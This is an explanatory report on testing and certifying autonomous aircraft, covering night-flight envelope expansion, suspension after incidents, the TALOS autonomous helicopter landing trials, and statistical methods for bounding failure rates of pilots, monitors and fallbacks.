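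| Unsupervised use in the smallest envelope | The operator can explain every alarm and every use of the fallback. The flights cover the whole of the small envelope, including conditions near its limits. |

### Adding night flight

Suppose the parcel aircraft has a good record by day, and the operator wants to fly it at night in clear weather. The change formally removes only the sun-angle limit, but five other conditions in the envelope depend at least partly on cameras, whose images will be very different at night.

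| Part of the system | What carries over from daytime | What the developer must test |
|---|---|---|
| Control link and lost-link route | Nearly everything | Repeat only the tests that a software change could affect |
| Autopilot that levels the wings and turns back | Nearly everything, because it uses motion sensors | Repeat a few flights as confirmation |
| Landing | The aircraft's response to wind and brakes | Repeat the landing tests with runway lights as the main visual guide |
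| Detection of other aircraft | Results for aircraft that broadcast their position | Repeat the camera tests with aircraft lights against stars and towns |
| Run-time monitor | The switching logic | Repeat the measurements of misses and false alarms. Add a new camera check for places with no visible horizon. |
| Remote pilot | Procedures and controls | Repeat the surprise takeovers with night images, including some at three in the morning |
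| Cloud ahead | Almost nothing from the cameras | New tests of whether the aircraft can detect unlit cloud before entering it |
| Runway lighting | Nothing | New tests of switching on the lights by radio, of lights that fail during an approach, and of lit roads that resemble runways |

The requirements review must also cover dusk. If the developer tests only in full daylight and full darkness, nobody will know how the cameras perform when runway lights appear against a bright sky. A one-hour flight that leaves on a winter afternoon could land in those conditions. The first night flights should keep to light crosswinds, so that the tests add only one new difficulty at a time.

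The developer can gather some evidence cheaply on night flights that human pilots are already making. The AI pilot would receive the camera images and calculate what to do, but it wouldn't be connected to the controls. This could show whether it finds the runway, but not how well it would recover from its own mistakes, because the human keeps the aircraft on course and the AI never sees the runway from the positions its errors would have led to.

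Retraining the same network on night images can also damage its daytime performance, so the developer needs to repeat the daytime tests. A separate network for night would leave the daytime one unchanged, but the developer would then have to test the switch between them, especially at dusk.

Approval to fly in cloud would take more new work, because the aircraft would have to navigate without a view, follow controllers' instructions to stay clear of other traffic, and deal with ice. A developer can test some of this in clear air by switching off the cameras, but would still need to make real flights in thin cloud.

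### Retesting, suspension and lapse

After a software update, the developer reruns old tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything, which is called *regression testing*. Simulated tests are inexpensive enough to repeat in full every time, but deciding which flights to repeat is harder. Rewording one radio message should affect little else, but retraining a neural network can alter its response to any image. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same recorded flights, find where their outputs differ most, and fly those situations with a safety pilot.

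The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence for certification when a validated run-time monitor can stop unsafe actions. An update to the AI pilot alone may therefore need fewer test flights than an update to the monitor or the fallback, but only for hazards the monitor covers. The operator should try the update on one supervised aircraft before installing it on the other nine, and keep the old version available.

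Before service begins, the operator and the authority should agree on which events will suspend unsupervised flight. Likely candidates are a failed fallback, an envelope exit that the monitor missed, and an intervention at Level 3 that reviewers judged necessary. The suspension should cover every aircraft with the same software, but it can be limited to the conditions involved if investigators know the cause. For example, if glare from a low sun on a damp runway makes an aircraft swerve, the operator could exclude that combination and continue to use dry runways. If the cause is unknown, all unsupervised flights should stop, because investigators can't tell which conditions are safe.

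Before those flights resume, testers should try to reproduce the incident in simulation. If they can't, the simulator probably lacks something important, and some of its earlier results are in doubt too. The corrected system should return to the earliest stage that could have caught the fault. For example, it should return to the requirements review if the envelope omitted a condition, or to bench tests if images reached the flight computer late. Correcting only the software would leave a gap in the tests that could let a similar fault through.

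A long period without flying calls for a smaller check. The Department of Defense recommends ongoing checks in service because the software's models have to remain valid for the environment. If the parcel aircraft has been parked all winter, the airport may have built a new hangar, the cameras may have shifted slightly, and the remote pilots will be out of practice. Before flights resume, it would be reasonable to require a camera inspection, a simulator session for each pilot and one supervised flight on the route.

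The authority should also count recent use separately for each condition. An aircraft could fly every day for a year without meeting a crosswind above 8 knots. Its permission to land in a 12-knot crosswind would then rest on old tests, perhaps of an earlier software version. The authority could lower the limit to 8 knots until the aircraft had made some supervised landings in stronger crosswinds.

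## What did a flight test of one complete autonomous task show?

The parcel aircraft is an invented example, but a real helicopter, a modified UH-1, went through something similar in 2017 and 2018. Its software chose a landing spot on unprepared ground and landed there by itself while a pilot watched. In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, published online in November 2020, Costello, Jewell and Xu concluded that the US Navy would have refused to certify the software for that one task on the basis of those flight records.

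The software, TALOS, came from Aurora Flight Sciences. It was the decision-making part of AACUS, an Office of Naval Research project to deliver supplies to Marines. A Marine asks for supplies, and the helicopter flies to the Marine, finds somewhere nearby to land, and waits to be unloaded. Costello and colleagues considered only the landing, for which TALOS had to find a suitable place itself. The navy already had an uncrewed helicopter, the MQ-8 Fire Scout, that could land by itself after losing its control link, but it flew to a point its operator had chosen in advance and didn't check whether the ground there was suitable.

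Costello was a navy commander, and Jewell was an experimental test pilot at Aurora, the company that built the system. The flights were technology demonstrations and nobody had applied for a certificate, but the three researchers judged the existing records as if someone had.

### How a navy pilot becomes an aircraft commander

The navy certifies aircraft and pilots separately. Its engineers clear an aircraft assuming that a qualified pilot will fly it, so a machine that replaces the pilot has to provide whatever the pilot's qualification guaranteed.

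Costello's 2020 dissertation, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, describes how a pilot becomes a helicopter aircraft commander. After initial helicopter training, the pilot joins a squadron for about three years and first qualifies as a second pilot. This requires a current instrument rating and skill in emergencies, navigation and night operations. To become a commander, the pilot also needs at least 500 flight hours, including 150 in helicopters, and must complete a syllabus that runs from simple navigation flights to complicated tactical ones.

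The candidate then goes before an oral board, which typically lasts two hours. Costello sat in on three of these boards. A junior officer asks questions with fixed answers, such as an oil pressure limit. Senior officers then describe situations the candidate might face in command, to see how they think. If the board recommends the candidate, the squadron's commanding officer makes the final decision, based on trust in the pilot's judgement. One commanding officer asks candidates about a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery, a question that has no right answer to learn beforehand.

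Software could log 500 hours in a simulator quickly and would never forget an oil pressure limit. The invented situations are harder to replace. Leaders of two squadrons told Costello that a machine could probably do simple tasks. They doubted it could act like a qualified commander when something unplanned happened, and they were glad nobody was asking them to certify one.

### Turning a checklist into an envelope

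Navy and Marine Corps helicopter pilots use a checklist called SWEEP before they land on unprepared ground. The letters stand for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route, and power. The landing zone must be large enough. It must also be fairly level, because a helicopter that touches down on one skid first can tip over. Helicopters land with little forward speed, so even a crosswind of 5 to 10 knots may be too much. Engines produce less power at high elevation, and the pilot needs enough to hover. The pilot also needs an escape route in case, for example, a vehicle drives into the zone. Trainee commanders complete 17 training events on this kind of landing, totaling 36 flight hours.

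In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu turned the checklist into an operational envelope within which the software may make its own decisions. On an empty football field, for instance, it could land anywhere between the 15-yard lines, and nobody would need to predict the exact spot. The authority would only need to know that the software will never land where a check fails.

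The helicopter uses run-time assurance when deciding where to land. If a check fails before or during the approach, it must revert to known behaviour by flying the escape route back to a holding point and looking for another zone, or by returning to base if it is low on fuel.

The table compares the eight checks, which Costello and Xu wrote for a navy H-60, with what TALOS had on the smaller UH-1.

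| Check | Proposed limit for the H-60 | TALOS on the UH-1 | Did the flights test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Circle 75 feet (23 metres) across | Clear circle with a radius of 10 metres, and another 10 metres to any obstacle | Yes |
| Slope | 5° forward or back, 2° sideways | Less than 3° | Yes, but how close the zones came to the limit is unknown |
| Obstructions | Nothing that would hinder a safe landing | Any object 11 inches (28 cm) high rules out the ground around it | Yes |
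| Wind | Headwind of 2 to 20 knots, crosswind under 5 | Estimate from the helicopter's controls and its track over the ground | Partly |
| Power | 10% to spare | No check | No |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet | No check | No |
| Route in | A valid route exists | Software plans the route | Not scored separately |
| Escape route | A valid route exists | Software plans the route before the approach | Yes, but only simple routes |

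The eight yes-or-no answers can combine in 256 ways, and the rules permit a landing only when all eight are yes. An official can therefore list every combination and confirm that the rules reject the other 255. Costello and Xu also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, on a simplified version of the rules. They then tried the rules on 11 imaginary zones. The rules accepted the one zone that met every condition and rejected the other ten, each of which failed one condition. Four navy commanders with the authority to qualify pilots agreed that the checks would be sufficient if the assumptions behind them were valid.

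That proviso matters because the logic starts from the eight answers and doesn't test whether they are right. The obstruction check relies on the software to tell a dangerous object from a harmless one, which is much of what a pilot's judgement is for. The rules can be consistent and still fail because the software mistakes a tumbleweed for a rock.

Even a simple numerical limit can give the wrong result. The football field example assumes calm wind, but the wind check requires at least 2 knots of headwind. A pilot would know what the rule meant, but a program that followed it literally would refuse to land on an ideal field on a still day.

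In some ways, the limits on TALOS were stricter than those proposed for the H-60. TALOS needed 20 metres between the centre of its landing spot and the nearest obstacle, although the UH-1's rotor extends only about 7.4 metres from its hub. A circle with a 20-metre radius has about three times the area of the circle proposed for the H-60. TALOS was also limited to slopes of 3°, half the UH-1's own limit of 6°.

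However, TALOS stopped updating its wind estimate at 50 feet above the ground during the approach and used the last value from there on. Costello and Xu point out that wind often shifts near the ground in these zones, and that pilots have to keep assessing it until they land.

### Six flights in Virginia

The armed forces test new equipment in two ways. *Developmental testing* checks whether the equipment meets its contract requirements, such as reaching 300 knots in level flight at 10,000 feet. Trained test pilots fly planned tests with objective results. Equipment that passes can still fail *operational testing*, which checks whether ordinary crews can use it to do the job in realistic conditions. That judgment rests mostly on expert opinion.

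Costello and colleagues treated six flights at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, between 11 December 2017 and 24 January 2018 as the developmental tests. To pass, TALOS had to make 25 autonomous landings without a safety problem. The researchers chose that number themselves after the flights, so TALOS's pass is weaker evidence than it would be if the criterion had been set in advance.

The test team put equipment cases about 18 inches high in known places and checked whether TALOS chose a clear spot among them. Its laser scanner mapped the area as the helicopter approached. Distant ground first appeared as "not enough data", and the map became more certain as the helicopter came closer. To test the escape route, someone drove a golf cart into the landing zone during the approach. TALOS had to detect the cart, abandon the landing and fly back to its holding point.

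TALOS made 33 landings and passed every test of size, obstructions and slope. It also passed the golf cart test on all five flights that included it. Costello and colleagues concluded that TALOS would have gone on to operational testing.

The flights still revealed some weaknesses. TALOS stopped searching at the first spot that met its rules, even if a better one was available. On the first flight it chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground, and the safety pilot took over and landed elsewhere. On the second flight the pilot took over to park near senior Marine officers who were waiting to see the helicopter, which TALOS had no way to take into account.

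On the second flight, the helicopter also strayed outside its planned escape route, because the plan didn't match how the helicopter could manoeuvre. It got away safely. But this seems more serious for certification than a poor choice of parking place, because the approval method depends on the helicopter reverting to known behaviour at the edge of its envelope. On another flight, in wind of 14 knots with gusts to 19, the landings stayed within limits but were less consistent.

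### Fifteen flights in the desert

The Marines were impressed enough to ask for the helicopter at a large training exercise at Twentynine Palms, in the California desert. It made 15 flights between 29 April and 23 May 2018, five to prepare and ten in support of the exercise. Costello and colleagues treated these as the operational tests. Marines chose where they wanted their supplies, and the obstacles were whatever was already there.

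The first flight exposed a problem with brush that had not come up in the tests in Virginia. The zones at Quantico had been clear of it, but the desert had plants ranging from tumbleweeds to shoulder-high bushes. TALOS assessed four zones and found room to land in only two. The safety pilot thought the crew could have landed the UH-1 in a zone that TALOS rejected, though only with careful work.

TALOS treated any object 11 inches high as an obstacle and ruled out the ground around it, even if the object was a tumbleweed that a pilot would know the air from the rotor would blow away. On a later flight, Marines needed water, but TALOS couldn't find an acceptable landing spot among the plants where they were waiting, so the safety pilot had to land by hand.

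On another flight, Marines had marked the landing place on a dirt runway with sandbags, as they normally do. TALOS classified the sandbags as obstacles and chose a different spot. The pilot took over and landed at the marked place to refuel. TALOS made its other six landings that day without trouble.

TALOS handled dust better than its developers had feared. A helicopter's rotor can throw up so much sand that the crew can't see the ground, which pilots call a *brownout*. The developers worried that the laser scanner would register the dust as an obstacle, causing TALOS to abandon good landings. TALOS handled several dusty landings without a problem and completed one in what the safety pilot considered a full brownout, so a machine may have an advantage over people in these conditions.

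| What the safety pilot judged | Flights on which he agreed | Flights on which he disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the zone | 14 | 1 |
| Slope | 15 | 0 |
| Freedom from obstructions | 13 | 2 |
| Choice of landing spot | 13 | 1 |
| Abandoned approach | 3 | 0 |

One flight has no score for the landing spot, and only three have a score for an abandoned approach. The results for slope are encouraging because pilots find slope especially hard to judge from the air. Costello and colleagues report 46 landings in total, but their figures for the individual flights add up to 47.

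The researchers found TALOS neither effective nor suitable for the task. Senior naval officers who qualify aircraft commanders looked at the results and all agreed that TALOS couldn't make the decisions expected of a commander. But the researchers concluded that none of its decisions would have led to an unsafe condition.

### What the flights left out

The records for the 21 test flights list no landings aborted by the safety pilot, but that count includes only landings aborted because TALOS broke a requirement or endangered the flight. The pilot took over on at least four flights for other reasons, so the zero alone would wrongly suggest that TALOS needed no help. Joslin's intervention scale could mislead in the other direction, because it rates every intervention during landing at the highest level, including one made to park closer to some officers. Test records need to count takeovers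 made to protect people separately from those made to complete the task.

The flights did not test power or elevation checks because TALOS had neither, and all the zones left the helicopter with more than 5% of its power to spare. Costello and colleagues say a power limit would be simple to add. That is probably true of the software, but the helicopter would also need reliable measurements of its engine performance. Someone would also have to test whether it turned away in time on a hot day in the mountains, which the flights at Quantico and in the desert can't show.

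All the zones had simple escape routes, so the tests didn't show whether TALOS could find its way out from between buildings. The researchers also didn't assess the software's resilience to faults.

The flights tested the human's role even less. Operational tests are meant to use ordinary crews, but the same experimental test pilot flew all 21 flights and watched the system throughout, so he could easily step in when it picked a poor spot. The flights don't show whether a pilot who had been reading, or one on the ground watching a delayed picture, could do the same. His opinion was also the standard for judging the desert flights, although a committee of flight-test experts drew the conclusions.

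### A lack of judgement or a short list of conditions?

Costello and colleagues conclude that TALOS could do the task in controlled conditions but lacked the judgement to deal with conditions its programmers hadn't foreseen. The evidence supports them if TALOS is meant to replace an aircraft commander, but the desert flights look considerably better if it only needs a limited certificate, with a human ready to take over.

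TALOS had a rule about objects 11 inches high, and it declined to land when it found bushes of that height, which was correct under its own envelope. As a demonstration system, it had a large safety margin, and the researchers acknowledge that its limits were too strict for the desert. An operator could restrict it to bare ground and send a human crew everywhere else. That restriction might make it nearly useless to Marines in a desert full of shrubs, and failing to deliver water can be dangerous. These are reasons not to buy the system, but they don't show that its landings are unsafe.

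Relaxing the rule would be harder because the software would need to distinguish a thin bush from a rock of the same height. Costello and colleagues suggest better sensors and training images for this. A machine-learned classifier would let the helicopter land in more places, but it could also mistake a rock for a bush. The height rule almost never leads to that mistake, and a tester can check it with a tape measure. These flights are more than eight years old, and current image recognition would probably identify plants better, but the developer would still have to measure how often it was wrong.

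A change of procedure would be enough to solve the sandbag problem. The Marines could mark the place with flat panels, or they could designate a spot to the software, which would treat the markers there as harmless. Neither change would help with other unfamiliar objects.

The landing spots near the road and the people are the best evidence that the envelope itself was incomplete, because they met every TALOS rule and the pilot still didn't want to land there. SWEEP has no separate item for distance from bystanders, presumably because pilots don't need the reminder, and Costello and Xu carried this omission into their rules for a machine. A minimum distance from people and roads would be an easy rule to write once someone noticed the gap.

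Each of these failures therefore has a fairly specific remedy, and none proves that a machine can't do the job. The officers could reply that they trust a commander to handle problems nobody has anticipated, and that a longer list of conditions doesn't give them the same confidence in a machine. This objection is a good one when nobody can take over the helicopter, but it is weaker when the helicopter refuses a doubtful landing and hands over to someone who can judge it.

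Wrongly accepting a landing spot is also the harder mistake for testers to find. Everybody noticed when TALOS wrongly rejected a zone, because the Marines didn't get their water until the pilot stepped in. But testers learned of its mistake in accepting a spot near people only because a pilot objected. Otherwise TALOS would have landed there, probably without incident. Testers who want to find missing conditions should therefore ask the safety pilot to rate every landing spot, including those where the landing went well.

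They should also let someone else choose the zones. In Virginia, the same list of requirements shaped both the tests and the software, so both covered equipment cases but not bushes. One flight in the desert revealed the omission. A developer could have found it much earlier by running the software on recorded scans of places where Marines actually land.

### Measuring what the machine knows

Costello also tried to measure part of a pilot's judgement. Aircraft designers once thought a pilot's opinion of an aircraft's handling was too subjective for design standards, but the Cooper-Harper scale later gave them a way to measure it. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* proposes an objective measure of adequate *situational awareness*, which is how much accurate information the pilot or software has about what is going on around the aircraft.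 As sensors get worse, the software eventually has too little information to make a sound decision, and Costello wanted to find that point.

Costello simulated an aircraft that combines a radar with an infrared sensor. Each sensor measures direction, elevation angle and range, which gives six possible sources of error. He ran 729 combinations of error sizes and fitted equations that predict how far off the combined position estimate will be at distances of 20 and 10 nautical miles. He then compared the equations with 25 more simulations that used random error sizes.

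An authority could use such a measure as one more limit on the envelope. If a task required a position accurate to 100 metres, the authority could use the equations to calculate how much sensor error the aircraft could tolerate before it had to revert to known behaviour. This kind of limit would suit the parcel aircraft, whose cameras get gradually worse in haze. But the work was a simulation of a different task, so a developer would have to repeat it with the real sensors.

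It also measures only part of what a pilot means by awareness. At the dirt runway, TALOS detected the sandbags and avoided them. A more accurate position wouldn't have helped, because the software could not identify the sandbags as markers the Marines had placed to show it where to land.

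## How much testing is enough for a limited envelope?

TALOS made about 80 landings in Virginia and California, and the researchers concluded that none of its decisions would have led to an unsafe condition. A system that landed unsafely one time in 27 would have about a 5% chance of completing 80 landings safely, so the record is strong evidence against a system worse than that, but it can't rule out one that lands unsafely somewhat less often.

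The same reasoning applies to flight hours. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of flying *n* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*n*), which drops to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. After *n* failure-free hours, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. With 3,000 failure-free hours, the tester can claim a rate below one failure per 1,000 hours. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate at or above that limit would have had at most a 5% chance of flying those hours without a failure.

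The size of the envelope doesn't appear in this formula. A thousand clean hours on one route in good weather give the same limit as a thousand clean hours across the country, but that limit applies only to that route in good weather. A narrow envelope helps because testers can more easily fly a fair sample of it.

The formula also assumes that neither the system nor its conditions change. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only for the software version that produced them. Strictly, an update on the last day of a 3,000-hour test resets the count to zero.

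### From light aircraft to airliners

US general aviation (most flying outside the airlines and the armed forces) has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. FAA guidance for the simplest light aircraft has used a limit of one catastrophic system failure per million hours. For airliners, the usual limit is one per billion hours. The last column of the table assumes a fleet of ten aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year.

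| Target | Rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for ten aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the fatal accident rate of US general aviation | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 30 years |
| Catastrophic system failure, simplest light aircraft | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 300 years |
| Catastrophic system failure, airliner | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 300,000 years |

The airliner figure is less extravagant than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. An airliner also has many critical systems, each of which could fail. The requirement they quote excludes software faults. They consider this exemption unreasonable when engineers have to quantify every other risk.

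Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 1.1 million years before failing, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years for the first failure.

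Developers can't count on saving time by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that often cause errors show up early, leaving those that rarely do. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

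Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for predicting future performance from a clean record alone. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* clean hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 clean hours, a system has a 91% chance of 100 more but only an even chance of another 1,000. That record might justify a short trial, but it is far too little to justify years of service.

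### Where the accidents would come from

Counting hours treats every hour of flight alike. With a limited envelope, much of the danger may come from the few minutes after the aircraft leaves it. The accident rate per hour is then:

*a* + *r*[*m* · *u* + (1 − *m*) · *f*]

Here *a* is the accident rate inside the envelope and *r* is the number of exits per hour. The run-time monitor misses a fraction *m* of exits, and a missed exit ends in an accident with probability *u*. An exit with a warning ends in an accident with probability *f*, which covers both the human takeover and the fallback.

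Suppose the parcel aircraft has *a* = 0.000001, *r* = 0.02, *m* = 0.01, *u* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.001. These values are invented, though *r* matches the earlier assumption that one hour-long flight in 50 leaves the envelope.

| Source of accidents | Calculation | Accidents per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight inside the envelope | *a* | 0.000001 | 0.8% |
| Missed exits | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.0001 | 82.8% |
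| Warned exits | 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.001 | 0.00002 | 16.4% |
| **Total** | | **0.00012** | |

That is about one accident every 8,300 hours. Making the AI pilot ten times safer inside its envelope would reduce the total accident rate by less than 1%. The rate would fall by about three-quarters if the monitor missed one envelope exit in 1,000 instead of one in 100, and by nearly half if there were half as many exits.

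A stricter envelope can raise the total accident rate. Suppose the developer raises the minimum visibility from 5 miles to 6, and exits from the envelope become twice as common. If nothing else changes, the accident rate doubles. A missed exit should now be less likely to cause an accident, because an aircraft in slightly less than 6 miles of visibility isn't in much danger. But with these numbers, *u* would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.2 to bring the accident rate back to where it started.

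The small share of accidents from flight inside the envelope is also an assumption, and demonstrating it by flying alone would take 3 million accident-free hours. If *a* were 0.0001, flight inside the envelope would cause nearly half of all accidents, and showing that *a* is no higher than that would still take 30,000 accident-free hours. Good evidence about flight inside the envelope is therefore needed even if the monitor has been thoroughly tested.

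### Counting exits instead of hours

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of exits from the envelope, testers need to see it catch at least 299 in a row. A monitor that misses 1% of exits would have just under a 5% chance of doing that (0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495). If exits occur naturally at 0.02 per hour, 299 of them would take about 15,000 flight hours. Showing that *f*, the chance that a takeover ends in an accident, is below 0.1% takes 2,995 accident-free takeovers, or about 150,000 hours.

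Testers have to induce exits, because waiting for them would take longer than flying 25,000 hours and counting accidents. Those hours would be enough to support the total of 0.00012, but testers would risk about three accidents if the true rate were at that limit. If they induce six exits an hour, the monitor test takes about 50 flight hours and the takeover test about 500. A safety pilot must prevent any real accident, so a failure in these tests is an intervention that reviewers later judge necessary.

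Butler and Finelli's calculations show why inducing exits saves so much time. A flight control program that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target. A program that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years. Takeovers are rare, like the second program's inputs, but each test takes minutes and somebody has to judge the result.

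Even a good monitor can fail a test that allows no misses. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the allowed rate, it has a 22% chance of catching 299 exits in a row. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The developer could decide beforehand to allow one miss, which raises the number of exits needed to 473 but gives the 0.1% monitor a 92% chance of passing. If the developer instead adds exits after a miss without having planned to, the result no longer carries 95% confidence.

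### When test exits differ from real ones

The calculation assumes that the induced exits are a fair sample of the ones that will happen in service. Testers can't produce haze on demand, so they might put a film over the camera, feed false readings to a sensor, or temporarily raise the visibility limit to 8 miles so that ordinary haze triggers an exit while the aircraft is still safe. None of these methods fully reproduces a real exit. For example, a film doesn't thicken with distance as haze does, and a test at 8 miles can't establish how well the cameras estimate visibility at 5 miles.

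The test can also have the wrong mix of causes. Suppose 2% of real exits involve glare from a low sun on a damp runway, the monitor misses all of them, and the test includes none. The monitor could then catch all 299 test exits and still miss at least 2% in service. If testers divide the 299 equally among ten causes, they get about 30 exits per cause, enough to show only that the monitor misses fewer than about 10% for each. To show that it misses fewer than 1% for each, they need 299 exits per cause, or 2,990 in total.

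Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, object more generally that testers probably don't know how often each combination of inputs, memory and mission will occur, so they can't draw a fair sample. This is less of a problem for normal flight within a limited envelope. But an aircraft that leaves the envelope can end up in almost any conditions outside it, including ones the developer excluded because they were hard to test.

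Exits may also be correlated. If testers induce ten exits on each of 30 hazy afternoons, and the haze affects all ten almost identically, the 300 exits may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. Repeating the flights on other days and at other airports would help more than adding exits on the same afternoon.

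### When the human and the fallback fail together

Testing the human and the fallback separately appears to take far fewer tests than testing them together. If each completes 299 tests without a failure, the developer can claim that each fails less than 1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate below 0.01%, which would take nearly 30,000 tests to demonstrate directly.

Multiplying the human's failure rate by the fallback's gives the joint failure rate only if the two fail independently, and they may not. Suppose nine in ten exits from the envelope are easy, and neither the human nor the fallback ever fails on them. On the remaining hard exits, each fails 10% of the time. Each then fails on 1% of all exits, so multiplying the averages gives a joint rate of 0.01%. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, ten times as high, even though neither failure causes the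 other on any given hard exit.

Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs that separate teams write from the same specification. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

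A human and an autopilot are less alike than two programs, but the same haze can hide the runway from both, and a wrong altitude reading could mislead both. One can also directly affect the other. A pilot who takes over late and makes a wrong turn may leave the fallback with a steeply banked aircraft near the ground.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to show that two versions of a program fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, testers would probably not see it happen in 100 years of running the system.

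Testers can avoid assuming that the human and the fallback fail independently by measuring how often the fallback fails when the human has already failed. They would record the simulator situations in which remote pilots reacted late or wrongly, and start the fallback from those. If the pilots fail in fewer than 1% of exits and the fallback then fails in fewer than 1% of the recorded situations, testers can multiply the two rates. Collecting enough human failures is difficult, because a pilot who fails once in 300 takeovers would need about 90,000 takeovers to produce 299 failures.

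### Simulation and rare events

A simulator can produce a million exits from the envelope overnight. If the monitor catches all of them, its miss rate in the simulator is almost certainly below 0.0003%. But if one real exit in 100 has a cause that the simulator doesn't reproduce, the monitor could still miss 1% of real exits. More simulated flights won't reduce that 1% unless the simulator is improved to reproduce the missing causes.

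*Importance sampling* makes simulation more efficient by running dangerous cases more often than they really occur and then weighting the results to correct for it. Suppose haze closes in very fast in one exit out of 10,000, and the aircraft never has an accident in slower haze. Testers simulate 1,000 exits and make the haze fast in 100 of them, 1,000 times its natural share. If five end in an accident, each counts as a thousandth of an accident, so the estimated rate is 0.005 in 1,000 exits, or one in 200,000. Ordinary simulation would need 200,000 exits on average to produce one accident.

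The estimate depends on the accuracy of the one in 10,000 figure. If fast haze is really ten times as common, so are the accidents. Testers also have to know which conditions are dangerous, because a method that concentrates on fast haze may rarely sample slow haze combined with a dirty lens.

A related method, *splitting*, needs less advance knowledge of the causes. Testers save every simulated flight that loses some of its safety margin, then restart many copies from that point with small random changes. If one flight in 20 reaches a first danger level, one in 20 of those reaches a second, and one in 20 of those crashes, the accident rate is one in 8,000 flights. Testers can estimate each step from a few hundred runs. Splitting works well when danger builds gradually, but poorly for a camera failure that comes without warning.

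### Counting what the developer already knows

The zero-failure bound uses only the test results. A developer who has verified a simple monitor and tested it in simulation already has some reason to expect it to work. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior belief with the test results, but this normally requires assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. When there are almost no failures in the data, the answer depends heavily on those probabilities, which somebody chose for convenience.

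*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a weaker limit *p* is at least:

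θ(1 − ε)^*n* ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

In this worst case, a good system only just meets its goal and a bad one only just misses the limit, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. For the parcel aircraft's monitor, let the goal be a miss rate of 0.1% and the limit 1%. The number of exits the monitor must catch without a miss is then:

| Prior confidence that the monitor meets its 0.1% goal | Exits needed for 95% confidence in the 1% limit |
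|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |
| Not used (zero-failure bound) | 299 |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required testing by almost three-quarters, but an even chance of success doesn't reduce it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. A widely cited RAND study had calculated that a car needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is as safe as human drivers. That figure falls to 69 million if the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million if the assessor starts with 10% confidence. No amount of fatality-free driving can support a claim that the car is safer than this engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower fatality rates.

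The 90% therefore needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved sound. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor has no other evidence, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90%, a company would need about eight earlier monitors, all successful and truly comparable. Few companies building AI pilots can have such a record yet.

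The same approach can be used to apply evidence from one version or place to another, but even small doubts add a lot of testing. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further miles there. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. An operator who wants to add a new route for the parcel aircraft would face a similar calculation, and would need the most further testing where the new route differs in some way nobody can quantify.

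Poor records can undermine the method too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor whose log lists its errors without recording whether they were missed dangers or false alarms. Treating all errors alike may be less cautious than it seems, because a good monitor's errors might be almost all false alarms. In that case, even one missed danger would be strong evidence that the monitor is bad, but an assessor could not identify it from a log that records only "one error".

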